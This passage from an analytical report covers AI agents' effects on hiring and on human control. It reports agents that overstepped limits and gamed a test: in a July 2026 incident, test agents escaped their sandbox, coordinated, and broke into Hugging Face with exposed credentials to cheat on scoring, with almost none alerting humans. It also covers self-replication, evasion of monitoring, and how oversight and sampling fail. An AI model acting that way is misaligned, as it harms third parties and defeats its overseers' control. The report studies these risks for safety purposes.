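None of these studies shows whether the clients who stopped hiring freelancers were the ones who started buying AI. Stevens (2026) could check this in *Payrolls to Prompts* because he works for Ramp, which handles other companies' payments. He sampled firms that bought freelance work through platforms in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85%. The AI share rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so the firms must have spent most of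 that money on something other than replacing freelancers.

Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar less spent on freelance platforms was accompanied by three cents more spent on AI. In the next group, it was thirty cents. At three cents per dollar, AI would replace a $200 project for $6. But this figure includes only what the firm pays the AI company, which is *a* in the adoption rule. If an employee now spends an hour writing instructions and checking the result, the data don't include the cost of that hour.

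Stevens's choice of firms may also exaggerate the change. Companies often hire freelancers for a single project, so a sample of firms that were all buying freelance work in spring 2022 would probably show a decline by 2025 even without ChatGPT, and spending by the heaviest buyers could fall the most. Stevens notes that the most reliant firms had spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The shift from freelancers to AI is plausible, but the exchange rate of three cents is much less certain.

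### When one agent can take every job

If agents bid for work themselves, a few of them might take most of it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* tests this in AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform with no human workers. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform ranks bids by reputation and price, with some randomness added. Its main scoring rule is proportional to

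*q*^0.6 / *x*^0.4,

where *q* is the agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, and *x* is its bid as a share of the client's budget. If the leading agent has a reputation of 0.9 and bids the full budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid about 54% of the budget to match it.

Among people, the most sought-after freelancer would soon be fully booked, and a competitor would get the next job at full price. An agent that can run as many copies as it has clients never runs out of capacity. When the researchers let each agent hold more jobs at once, the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work. This is a rare experiment that changes only parallelism, though it was done only in simulation.

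Concentration was lower when there were more types of job. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64, because agents earned a separate reputation for each type. These runs used 100 agents that acted at random, so concentration didn't require clever strategy. In other runs, which used language models as the workers, the agents undercut one another and trained less when the platform published the winning bids.

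The simulation can't show displacement, because no people compete in it. It suggests that copying could give most of the income from agents' work to the owners of a few well-rated ones. Most clients would then depend on the same few agents, which would make correlated failure more likely.

### Share prices and 34.8 million job adverts

Chatbots explain the early freelance results, because agents were hardly in use at the time. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of agents across the American economy. They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. They counted a token as "agentic" if its response ended with the model calling a tool, for example to run code or query a database. Agentic tokens made up 0.3% of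 OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, about 8.5% that September and 76.8% a year later.

OpenRouter's data don't show which companies use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each company's exposure from its share price. For every listed company they estimated

*r* = α + β*F* + β_m·*r*_m + ε

over 26 weeks. Here *r* is the company's weekly share return, *r*_m is the return on the whole stock market (both in excess of a safe investment), and *F* is that week's growth in agentic tokens. The number they wanted was β. If an insurer's shares tend to beat the market in weeks when agent use surges, its β is high, and the study treats the insurer as highly exposed to agents.

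Borri and colleagues then compared companies' exposure to AI agents with their later job adverts, using 34.8 million adverts from 1,784 listed companies. Companies with exposure one standard deviation above average (higher than about five in six companies, if exposure follows a bell curve) had 2.11% lower growth in adverts over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. When they also included each company's exposure to AI use in general, agent exposure predicted 2.47% lower growth over six months, and general AI exposure was not significantly related to adverts.

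Companies that were about to cut hiring for other reasons might also have had unusual share prices, so Borri and colleagues fixed each company's exposure just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a major upgrade to its coding agent. In the months before the release, job adverts had followed similar paths at more and less exposed companies. Over the six months after it, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 4.73% lower growth in adverts, or 4.15% after allowing for general AI exposure. For an average company, the lower figure amounts to 82 fewer adverts out of about 2,000.

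Nearly all of the decline was in jobs for less experienced people. The table shows how much growth over the six months after the release differed with one standard deviation more exposure.

| Type of advert | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4% (not significant) |
| All other titles | −4.5% |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5% (not significant) |
| Less than six years' experience | −4.9% |
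| Expects the use of AI tools | −0.2% (not significant) |
| No mention of AI tools | −5.2% |

### Does this isolate tool access?

The study comes closer than the freelance research to separating one advantage from the rest, because Borri and colleagues calculated exposure separately for tokens that lead to a tool call and tokens that don't. When they included both measures in the same calculation, exposure to tool-calling tokens predicted 4.4% lower growth in adverts over the six months after the release, while exposure to other tokens predicted almost no difference.

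However, a tool call is a poor sign of autonomy, so the measure reflects tool access better than the ability to work alone for hours. It counts the tokens a chatbot produces to look up one web page for a user as agentic, but not the text of a report that an agent writes after fifty steps of research, if the final response calls no tool.

Tool access does not seem to be the full explanation, because the results differed between models. Exposure to agents built on closed models predicted 4.7% lower growth in job adverts, while exposure to agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, had no relation to later adverts. Open-weight models on OpenRouter can also call tools, so both kinds of exposure should have had an effect if tool access were enough to replace workers. The closed models may have done better work, in which case quality was again decisive, or OpenRouter's open-weight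 customers may differ from the companies in the study.

The release of Claude Code 2.0 doesn't isolate any one advantage either. It came out with a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and included features for delegating longer tasks, so quality, tools and running time all improved on the same day. If agents were directly replacing workers, the effect should have grown with their use. But the estimated effect was largest in January 2026, at −7.6%, and stood at about −5.4% in June, although agent use on OpenRouter had grown thirteenfold in between. The monthly estimates are uncertain, however, and companies may have cut hiring in anticipation.

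### What a share price can't show

Investors may be wrong about which companies will use agents, so Borri and colleagues checked whether companies with more exposure later mentioned AI agents in their official filings. One standard deviation more exposure raised the chance of a mention over the next six months by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 5.5%. So exposure is weakly connected to real interest in agents.

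The measure is also hard to interpret because it depends on whether a company's shares rise or fall as agent use grows. If customers could replace a software company's product with an agent, its shares would probably fall, so it would count as having low exposure even if agents threatened every job there. A company whose shares rise might expect to save on wages, or it might sell something that agents need. These companies have quite different reasons to change their hiring.

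Each company's exposure is estimated from only 26 weekly observations, and agentic traffic was small and erratic in the months before the Claude Code release, falling from 1.5 trillion tokens in May 2025 to 0.8 trillion in June. Random error of this kind usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so it can't explain the result. But anything else that began in autumn 2025 and slowed hiring at the same companies would produce the same pattern.

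The pattern across jobs is the best reason for caution about attributing the decline in adverts to agents. If agents were doing the advertised work, adverts should have fallen most for work that agents can do. Borri and colleagues tested this using three published ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Adverts for the highly exposed occupations fell somewhat more than others on one rating and somewhat less on the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. After the Claude Code release, adverts fell by an estimated 2.8% for production, transport and moving jobs, which include physical work that software agents cannot do, and by 2.7% for sales and office jobs. Adverts fell a lot at health companies but little at high technology companies, where coding agents should matter most. Companies might save money with agents in the office and become more careful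 about hiring everywhere, or technology companies might be recruiting people to build agents, but the data do not establish either explanation.

Exposure alone explains less than 1% of the differences between companies in the growth of their job adverts. Like the freelance studies, this study compares companies with one another, so it would miss a decline that affected all of them equally. Adverts also measure hiring rather than employment. If fewer people leave their jobs, a company needs fewer adverts to keep the same number of staff.

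Average advertised pay did not fall at the more exposed companies, but this is weak evidence about whether computing costs will one day cap wages. The average covers all of a company's adverts, so it rises when the company stops advertising low-paid junior jobs, even if no job pays more.

### Young workers

Payroll records avoid the problem with adverts because they count people who have jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records and found weaker employment growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. In August 2026 they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Borri and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hosseini and Lichtinger that junior employment declined at firms that had begun hiring people to integrate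 generative AI into their work.

Evidence from other countries is more mixed. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially (reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada fell in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in exposed jobs, which points to a cause other than AI, such as a weak economy.

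The adoption rule suggests a reason agents might replace junior staff first. A trainee accountant gets clear instructions, and a senior colleague checks the result. If an agent does the work instead, the same colleague can check it, so checking adds little to the agent's cost. The firm can then save money by using the agent even if it makes about as many mistakes as the trainee. A senior accountant's work often has no such check, and seniors have more to review as firms use more agents. But the same pattern would appear if employers were merely nervous about the future, since the easiest way to save money is to stop hiring trainees.

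The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But it leaves out trainees whom companies decided not to hire, and the payroll study found that reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap among young workers.

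## Arguments about which advantages make control harder to keep

Displacing workers can weaken human control even when every agent follows its instructions, because a company that doesn't hire trainees now may lack senior employees to check agents' work in ten years. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term passive loss of control for cases in which people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. Researchers have paid more attention to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's efforts to direct or stop them. They describe four main routes to loss of control, which rely on different advantages.

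| Route | Example | Advantages it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act faster than people can respond | Agents send thousands of wrong payments before anyone reads the alert | Speed or parallelism, with tool access |
| Many copies act together | Copies in hundreds of companies pursue the same unwanted aim | Copyability and parallelism |
| Copies run outside their owner's reach | A copy keeps working on a server that its developer can't switch off | Copyability and tool access |
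| People can't afford to withdraw the agents | A tax office has no clerks left who could do the agents' work | Copyability and tirelessness, because they make agents cheap |

The six advantages mostly affect how far a bad disposition could spread and how hard it would be to stop. Being fast or numerous doesn't give an agent a reason to misbehave. The European Union's code of practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), names eight possible sources of loss of control, including deception and power-seeking. Of these, only self-replication directly uses one of the six advantages.

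The 2026 edition of the international safety report sets three conditions for active loss of control. A system must have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position from which it can do harm, such as access to cloud servers or a power grid. Structural advantages contribute to the first and third. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction. The report concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control.

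One of the report's reasons, that agents couldn't work alone for long enough, has since become somewhat weaker. The report said the length of task agents could complete was doubling every seven months, but METR's November 2026 measurements showed it doubling about twice as fast. Those measurements don't test whether an agent could escape control, which would also require it to combine several abilities while people were trying to stop it.

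### Agents that act faster than people can respond

Suppose an insurer runs 100 agents, and each takes one action a minute, such as opening a file or paying a claim. Five employees review the actions and spend two minutes on each. The agents take 6,000 actions an hour and the employees can review 150, or 2.5%. In general, if *n* agents each take *r* actions an hour and *m* reviewers each check *v*, the share that someone reviews is

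*mv*/(*nr*).

This share would rise to 25% if the agents were ten times slower, or if there were ten of them instead of 100, so speed and parallelism add to the reviewers' workload in the same way. Tirelessness adds to it further. If the agents work 168 hours a week and the employees 40, the share falls to 0.6%. The insurer would then need 840 reviewers to check everything, more than eight for each agent.

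Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that companies shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. There is some evidence for the first outcome. The 2026 safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

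Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that need less human attention. A company can give each agent only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. It can also install circuit breakers, which stop operations automatically when a measure passes a set limit, and design systems so that people can reverse what an agent has done. If only 2% of the insurer's 6,000 hourly actions move money or delete records, the five employees can check all 120 of them each hour during the working day. Overnight, the agents could prepare payments and leave them for approval in the morning.

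This sorting works less well when the danger lies in a combination of steps. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example, though they use it to make a different point. Someone who plans to trick an employee by email can ask a model to summarize public profiles and write a persuasive message, and neither request contains evidence of the plan. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only an agent's final payment may miss the false entry that another agent made in the claim file an hour earlier.

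Reviewers could also check a random sample, which is better at finding repeated behavior than at catching single acts. If they check 2.5% of actions, they have a one in forty chance of seeing any particular bad action, and an agent would have to repeat it 28 times before they had an even chance of seeing it at least once. But if a shared fault makes all 100 agents send one wrong payment each hour, the reviewers have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of those payments in the first hour. So the insurer would probably discover a shared fault quickly if it showed up in everyday work.

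Agents also leave more records to inspect than people do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents doing AI research produce extensive logs and written reasoning, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which employees wouldn't accept. The paper distinguishes how much oversight a company needs from how much it can provide. Faster agents raise the need because they produce more code and make more decisions each hour. The insurer's agents would also produce a lot to check. If each action leaves 100 words in the logs, the agents write 600,000 words an hour, and about 42 people would have to read without a break to keep up.

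Other agents can read the logs, though they may miss the same things as the agents that wrote them. Even a complete log may leave out what matters, as happened when an agent made up the amounts on bills it couldn't read. Logs are most useful after an accident, when investigators know what to look for, but by then the company needs a way to undo the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas of work. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. This is a good answer for tasks with a clearly separate fast part. With a general-purpose agent, speed is decisive for control when the agent can do permanent harm before a person can notice and intervene. A bank can often recover a mistaken transfer the next day, but a hospital can't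 undo a leak of patient records to thousands of strangers. An institution can slow down only the steps where such harm is possible. A bank could, for example, hold every large transfer for a day and let its agents do everything else at full speed.

### Three hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. Earlier writers, including Bostrom, had mostly imagined a single system far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky assumed only that AI systems could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer.

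His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that the first such system would take 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run, adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The computing that went into training could then run the system for

10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Whoever trained it could use the same amount of computing to run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

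The estimate of 300 million copies depends only on the ratio between the two amounts of computing, so fairly large errors don't change the conclusion. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would still be 30 million. The argument depends mostly on copyability, because a single remote worker of ordinary ability, even one who never sleeps, is no threat to civilisation. Speed matters much less, because 300 million workers at a human pace would be enough to pose one.

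The main practical limit on copying is hardware. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman says that anyone who has the software can copy it freely, but every additional chip costs money. Running Karnofsky's 300 million copies for a year would take about 3 × 10²² calculations a second. That is more than thirty times Restrepo's estimate of all the world's computing in early 2023, which could have supported only about ten million such workers. But Karnofsky was imagining 2036, and companies have been buying chips quickly. The limit is more useful as a means of control than as a permanent barrier, because chips and data centres are physical things that governments can count.

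Counting the copies also overstates what they could achieve together. Teams of 100 agents have done worse than teams of 64, although a team of a thousand completed the Fermat proof. Nobody has tested a team close to the size Karnofsky describes.

Karnofsky answers several other objections. He thinks that unplugging the servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but that a large population of them would probably find human allies or some property where their owners couldn't shut them down. To the objection that software has no body, he replies that we would worry about hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet who wanted to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He also thinks that rival companies' systems wouldn't keep one another in check if the systems all had aims different from ours and were willing to cooperate.

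Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on that last condition. He deliberately assumes that the systems are trying to defeat humanity together and asks only whether they could succeed, leaving their motives for later posts. His calculation therefore shows how much harm a shared hostile aim might do, but doesn't estimate how likely such an aim is. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute an earlier step in the argument. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but think that people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. In Karnofsky's scenario, people hand over much of that power themselves because it is profitable to put agents in charge of companies, vehicles and weapons.

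### One disposition, many copies

Copies of one model don't need to plot together to fail together. Suppose a bank requires three agents to approve every large transfer, and each has a 1% chance of approving a particular fraudulent one. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them approve it is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If they are copies that share the same weakness, the second and third add no protection, and the chance can be as high as 1%, which is 10,000 times greater. With ten independent agents, the risk would be almost too small to write down. With ten copies, it could still be 1%.

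The 1% is an upper limit because copies don't always behave alike. They may see different documents, and a model's output is usually somewhat random. But even a little overlap in their failures makes the safeguard much weaker. If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that affects all three, they fail together about once in a thousand cases, a thousand times as often as independent agents would. Using models from different developers reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

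Agents that share a disposition are more likely to misbehave at the same time, although the average amount of misbehaviour stays the same. Among 100 agents that each misbehave with probability 1%, the expected number is one whether or not they are copies. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one misbehaves, and usually only one or two do. If they share a single disposition completely, there is a 99% chance that none misbehaves and a 1% chance that all 100 do. A company can probably cope with one or two misbehaving agents, as it copes with the occasional dishonest employee. If all 100 misbehave, the effect is more like a strike or a mutiny, and few companies have enough spare staff to cope with that.

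The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to whole societies. In an interview presented by Luisa Rodriguez, he says that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their best few models, about ten minds would effectively make the decisions. The copies might also cooperate without being asked, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

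Uniformity also makes faults easier to correct, because a fix to one model reaches every copy. If 5,000 clerks have learned a dangerous shortcut, their employer has to retrain each of them, which takes 10,000 hours at two hours each, whereas a developer can replace the model behind 5,000 agents in a single update. This ease of correction could make a population of copies safer than an equally large human workforce if their faults are discovered in small ways first.

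A fault that appears only in rare conditions gives no such warning. The insurer's reviewers might check a sample for years without seeing how the agents behave during a market crash, when every copy would face the same unfamiliar situation at once. Trying to correct a fault can also go wrong. According to the 2026 safety report, training that penalises a model for evading oversight can lead to outputs that evade the monitoring instead. The developer would then have copied a better-hidden fault into every agent, believing the problem was fixed.

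### Copies that their owner can't reach

A developer can update or shut down only the copies it controls. On the third route, a copy runs on hardware that belongs to someone else, or on hardware whose owner doesn't know the copy is using it. The developer can then no longer correct the copy, although other people may still be able to switch it off.

This route needs tool access as well as copyability. A model that can only produce text can't start a copy of itself, however easy it is to copy. An agent would also need somewhere to run and the means to keep running, and ordinary institutions control both. The 2026 safety report found that the models tested so far couldn't reliably complete important steps, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server when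 it had the opportunity. According to the report, this is still far from creating a copy that could survive attempts to remove it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown as early warning signs for researchers to track.

Limits on computing offer only partial protection. Karnofsky considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a few machines while plenty of other computing lies idle. A single agent that escaped could then make a few copies, earn money and rent more hardware, with little competition for it. Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But if computing for one agent rents for $6 an hour, a thousand copies would still have to pay over $50 million a year, and the companies that rent out computing could check who was paying.

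Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, including an agent that escapes and copies itself, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They argue that organisations don't give a system access to anything important until it has proved itself in less critical work, so one that ignored traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never get that access.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a system behaving much the same after its trial period as during it. The 2026 safety report found that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings,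 an advantage that employers of people don't have. Neither side can yet show whether detection will improve faster than deception. Until someone can, the safest restriction is one that doesn't rely on the agent's good behaviour, such as withholding the tools it would need to leave.

Copyability alone can also put a model beyond its developer's control, even if the model doesn't misbehave. The Singapore document warns that people may deliberately release highly agentic systems. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, the developer can't recall or correct the copies.

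### Agents that nobody can afford to withdraw

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system ever rebelled or escaped. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, administration and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content. If AI does more of this work, the government needs its citizens less, and formal controls such as voting may weaken as well.

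The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that rely on agents would have more money to influence politics, governments that relied on the same companies would hesitate to restrict them, and people might accept the result because AI produced much of what they read. Each step could be sensible for whoever took it. Kulveit and colleagues think employers have reason to adopt AI because it can be copied and doesn't tire, and that AI labour may become too fast and extensive for people to oversee. The advantages that displace workers would then also cause the loss of control.

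People might keep a working off switch for AI agents and still be unable to use it, because too few people could take over the agents' work. Suppose a tax office replaces 400 clerks with agents, and all but five of the clerks eventually leave. Each clerk can train two newcomers over two years, and the newcomers can then train others. The number of clerks triples every two years, so rebuilding the old workforce takes eight years. Until then, the office would have to keep using the agents to collect taxes, even agents it no longer trusted. The danger arises because only the agents can be copied. If trained clerks could be copied too, the office could replace the agents in an afternoon.

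Workers can lose skills even when they keep their jobs. The 2026 safety report cites a clinical study in which doctors who had worked with AI for several months were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who stop doing hands-on work will lose the detailed knowledge they need to find an agent's mistakes. The clinical study can't show how much skill people in other professions would lose, but it suggests that workers can come to depend on AI before it replaces any of them.

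Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious resistance. He argues that people respond to what they believe is coming, much as a rumour about a bank's solvency can start a run on it. Fear of advanced AI could therefore produce mass movements, restrictions or open conflict before the technology arrived. He calls such a rupture a social singularity. His argument has some historical support, since people have often changed how they used a technology. Klarna's return to hiring people for customer service is a small recent example.

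But whether resistance works depends on its timing. Klarna could rehire because people who knew how to deal with customers were still looking for work. Clerks can win concessions by striking while the tax office needs them, but they have much less bargaining power once agents can do all of their work. The conflict Jedlička expects might also end badly, since he says only that it would make the future less predictable. His objection is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed, but it doesn't show that withdrawing agents would be any easier once an office depends on them.

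Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, largely because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence after safety failures and fell behind the more careful Waymo. They say the market didn't work this way for social media, because nobody could easily trace the harm to a particular product. Dependence on agents looks more like social media. When an office can no longer do its own work, there is no single accident to trace the cause from, and the agents may be performing well at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor take such gradual harms seriously, but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

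Their general remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures that nobody predicted. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 essay for the same institute, argues that governments can improve resilience without extraordinary powers over AI companies, and discusses why they have so far been reluctant to pay for it. The tax office, for example, could rebuild its full staff in four years instead of eight if it kept 50 of its 400 clerks at work on real cases. At $60,000 a clerk, this would cost $3 million a year, an eighth of the old wage bill.

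A public office could decide to pay that cost. A private insurer that kept an eighth of its claims staff would have higher costs than a rival that kept none, and would see no benefit until something went wrong with the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators have ended similar races before, for example over fire safety in American garment factories, by making companies bear the cost of poor safety. A rule that every large insurer must be able to process a certain share of claims without agents would remove the rival's advantage, provided regulators introduced it while some people still knew how to process a claim.

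## What incidents and oversight figures show about loss of control

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. The agents had all six structural advantages at once, but they left records detailed enough to work out roughly what would have happened without each advantage.

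There are three main accounts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied what the agents wrote to one another and in their own reasoning (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concentrates on how the company's own security failed, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side.

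### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents without some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but they all used the same service for installing software. Some agents found that they could use this service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

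On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. The next afternoon another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. By the end of July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

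Hugging Face's engineers recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13 (UTC), according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for just under four and a half days. The true number is probably higher, because the engineers could count only the actions they recovered. The early actions took place on other companies' systems. The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's estimate quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the activity fell on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

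Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the attack three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI responded to an alert about its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. This incident was probably a deviation, the mildest degree, because the harm was limited and people could contain it. OpenAI still had to rebuild a cluster and stop all use of the main model involved.

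### What the agents were trying to do

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as their written reasoning shows, the agents were trying to get a good score.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these are impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they could produce the required answers, but they believed that a scoring program would read their records and reject any improperly obtained answer. They hoped to learn more about this program at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully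 without attacking anyone.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in how the scoring worked, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think information about the scoring mattered more. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test. Fortune (2026) reports that Redwood Research saw this as score-seeking rather than part of a longer-term scheme.

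The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, after which the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But the investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had tried. If one in a hundred had sent an alert, OpenAI would have received about a dozen warnings.

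OpenAI attributes this behaviour partly to training, in which agents had sometimes earned a reward by getting round restrictions when a tool was missing or a task was broken. This made them more likely to do it again. After the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software used in OpenAI's commercial products. The same model can therefore be much less dangerous without becoming slower or losing the ability to run in parallel.

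The attack might still have happened if the agents had been less likely to take part. If each agent had decided independently, a hundredfold reduction in that likelihood would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. Only one agent had to find the credentials, and it could pass them to any others willing to use them.

### Removing one advantage at a time

Nobody reran the incident without one of the agents' advantages, so the table separates what the investigations support from what is only an inference.

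| What the agents lose | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism, so that only one agent runs | The large joint projects fail, but a smaller break-in is still possible | Investigations for the projects, inference for the break-in |
| Shared messages | Agents can't pass on credentials or recruit others, and far fewer attack | Investigations |
| Any route to the internet | The agents can't reach Hugging Face | Investigations |
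| Speed, so that they work at a human pace | Hugging Face may stop them earlier, but OpenAI still misses the warnings | Inference for Hugging Face, OpenAI's report for the warnings |
| Long running time | Fewer agents join, but later ones may continue the work | Investigations for the first part, inference for the second |
| Copyability, so that their dispositions differ | Someone may be more likely to refuse or report the attack | Inference |

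**Parallelism.** Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have matched some of the group's achievements. Several depended on agents risking failure at their own tasks to get information for the others. They mainly have in mind the projects to deceive the scoring program. OpenAI attributes the main steps of the break-in to one instance of its research model, although Wijk and colleagues credit different agents with two of the most important discoveries. A single lucky agent might therefore have got in, but a large group is more likely to include one. If each agent independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding usable credentials, there is about an even chance that at least one of 700 agents will succeed.

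**Shared messages.** About 20% of the agents active on the message board were taking part in the attack before an agent confirmed that files on Hugging Face's servers could be read. The figure then rose to over 90%. Without messages, each agent would have had to find the credentials and the method itself. The board also served as external memory. The agent that had started it was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

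Erasing that memory did not solve the problem for long. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the service on July 6, but the main model's agents started a new one on July 8. That model had been in training while agents were using earlier boards, and deleting the files could not remove a habit that training had already put in the weights. On July 19, agents running a different internal model used material that the earlier attackers had left behind to regain administrator access to the service, so exact storage let them benefit from the work of agents that had already stopped.

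**Tool access.** The evidence is clearest for internet access, since the agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face without some route to it. They never had permission to use the open internet, so the failure was that a tool they did have gave them more access than OpenAI intended. The same service carried both their messages and their internet traffic, so it is hard to judge how much damage they would have done with only messaging or only internet access. An episode in May suggests that an agent with internet access can misuse it on its own. While looking for a missing file, an agent in a training run searched Hugging Face with a credential that somebody had exposed online.

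**Speed.** The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday afternoon, and their last recorded action came about 46 hours later, on Monday. They took 13 hours to gain wide access. At a quarter of that speed, they would have needed 52 hours, and Hugging Face would have locked them out first. This assumes Hugging Face would have noticed them just as soon, although a slower attack might have set off fewer alarms. The agents also benefited from working through the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes on any day.

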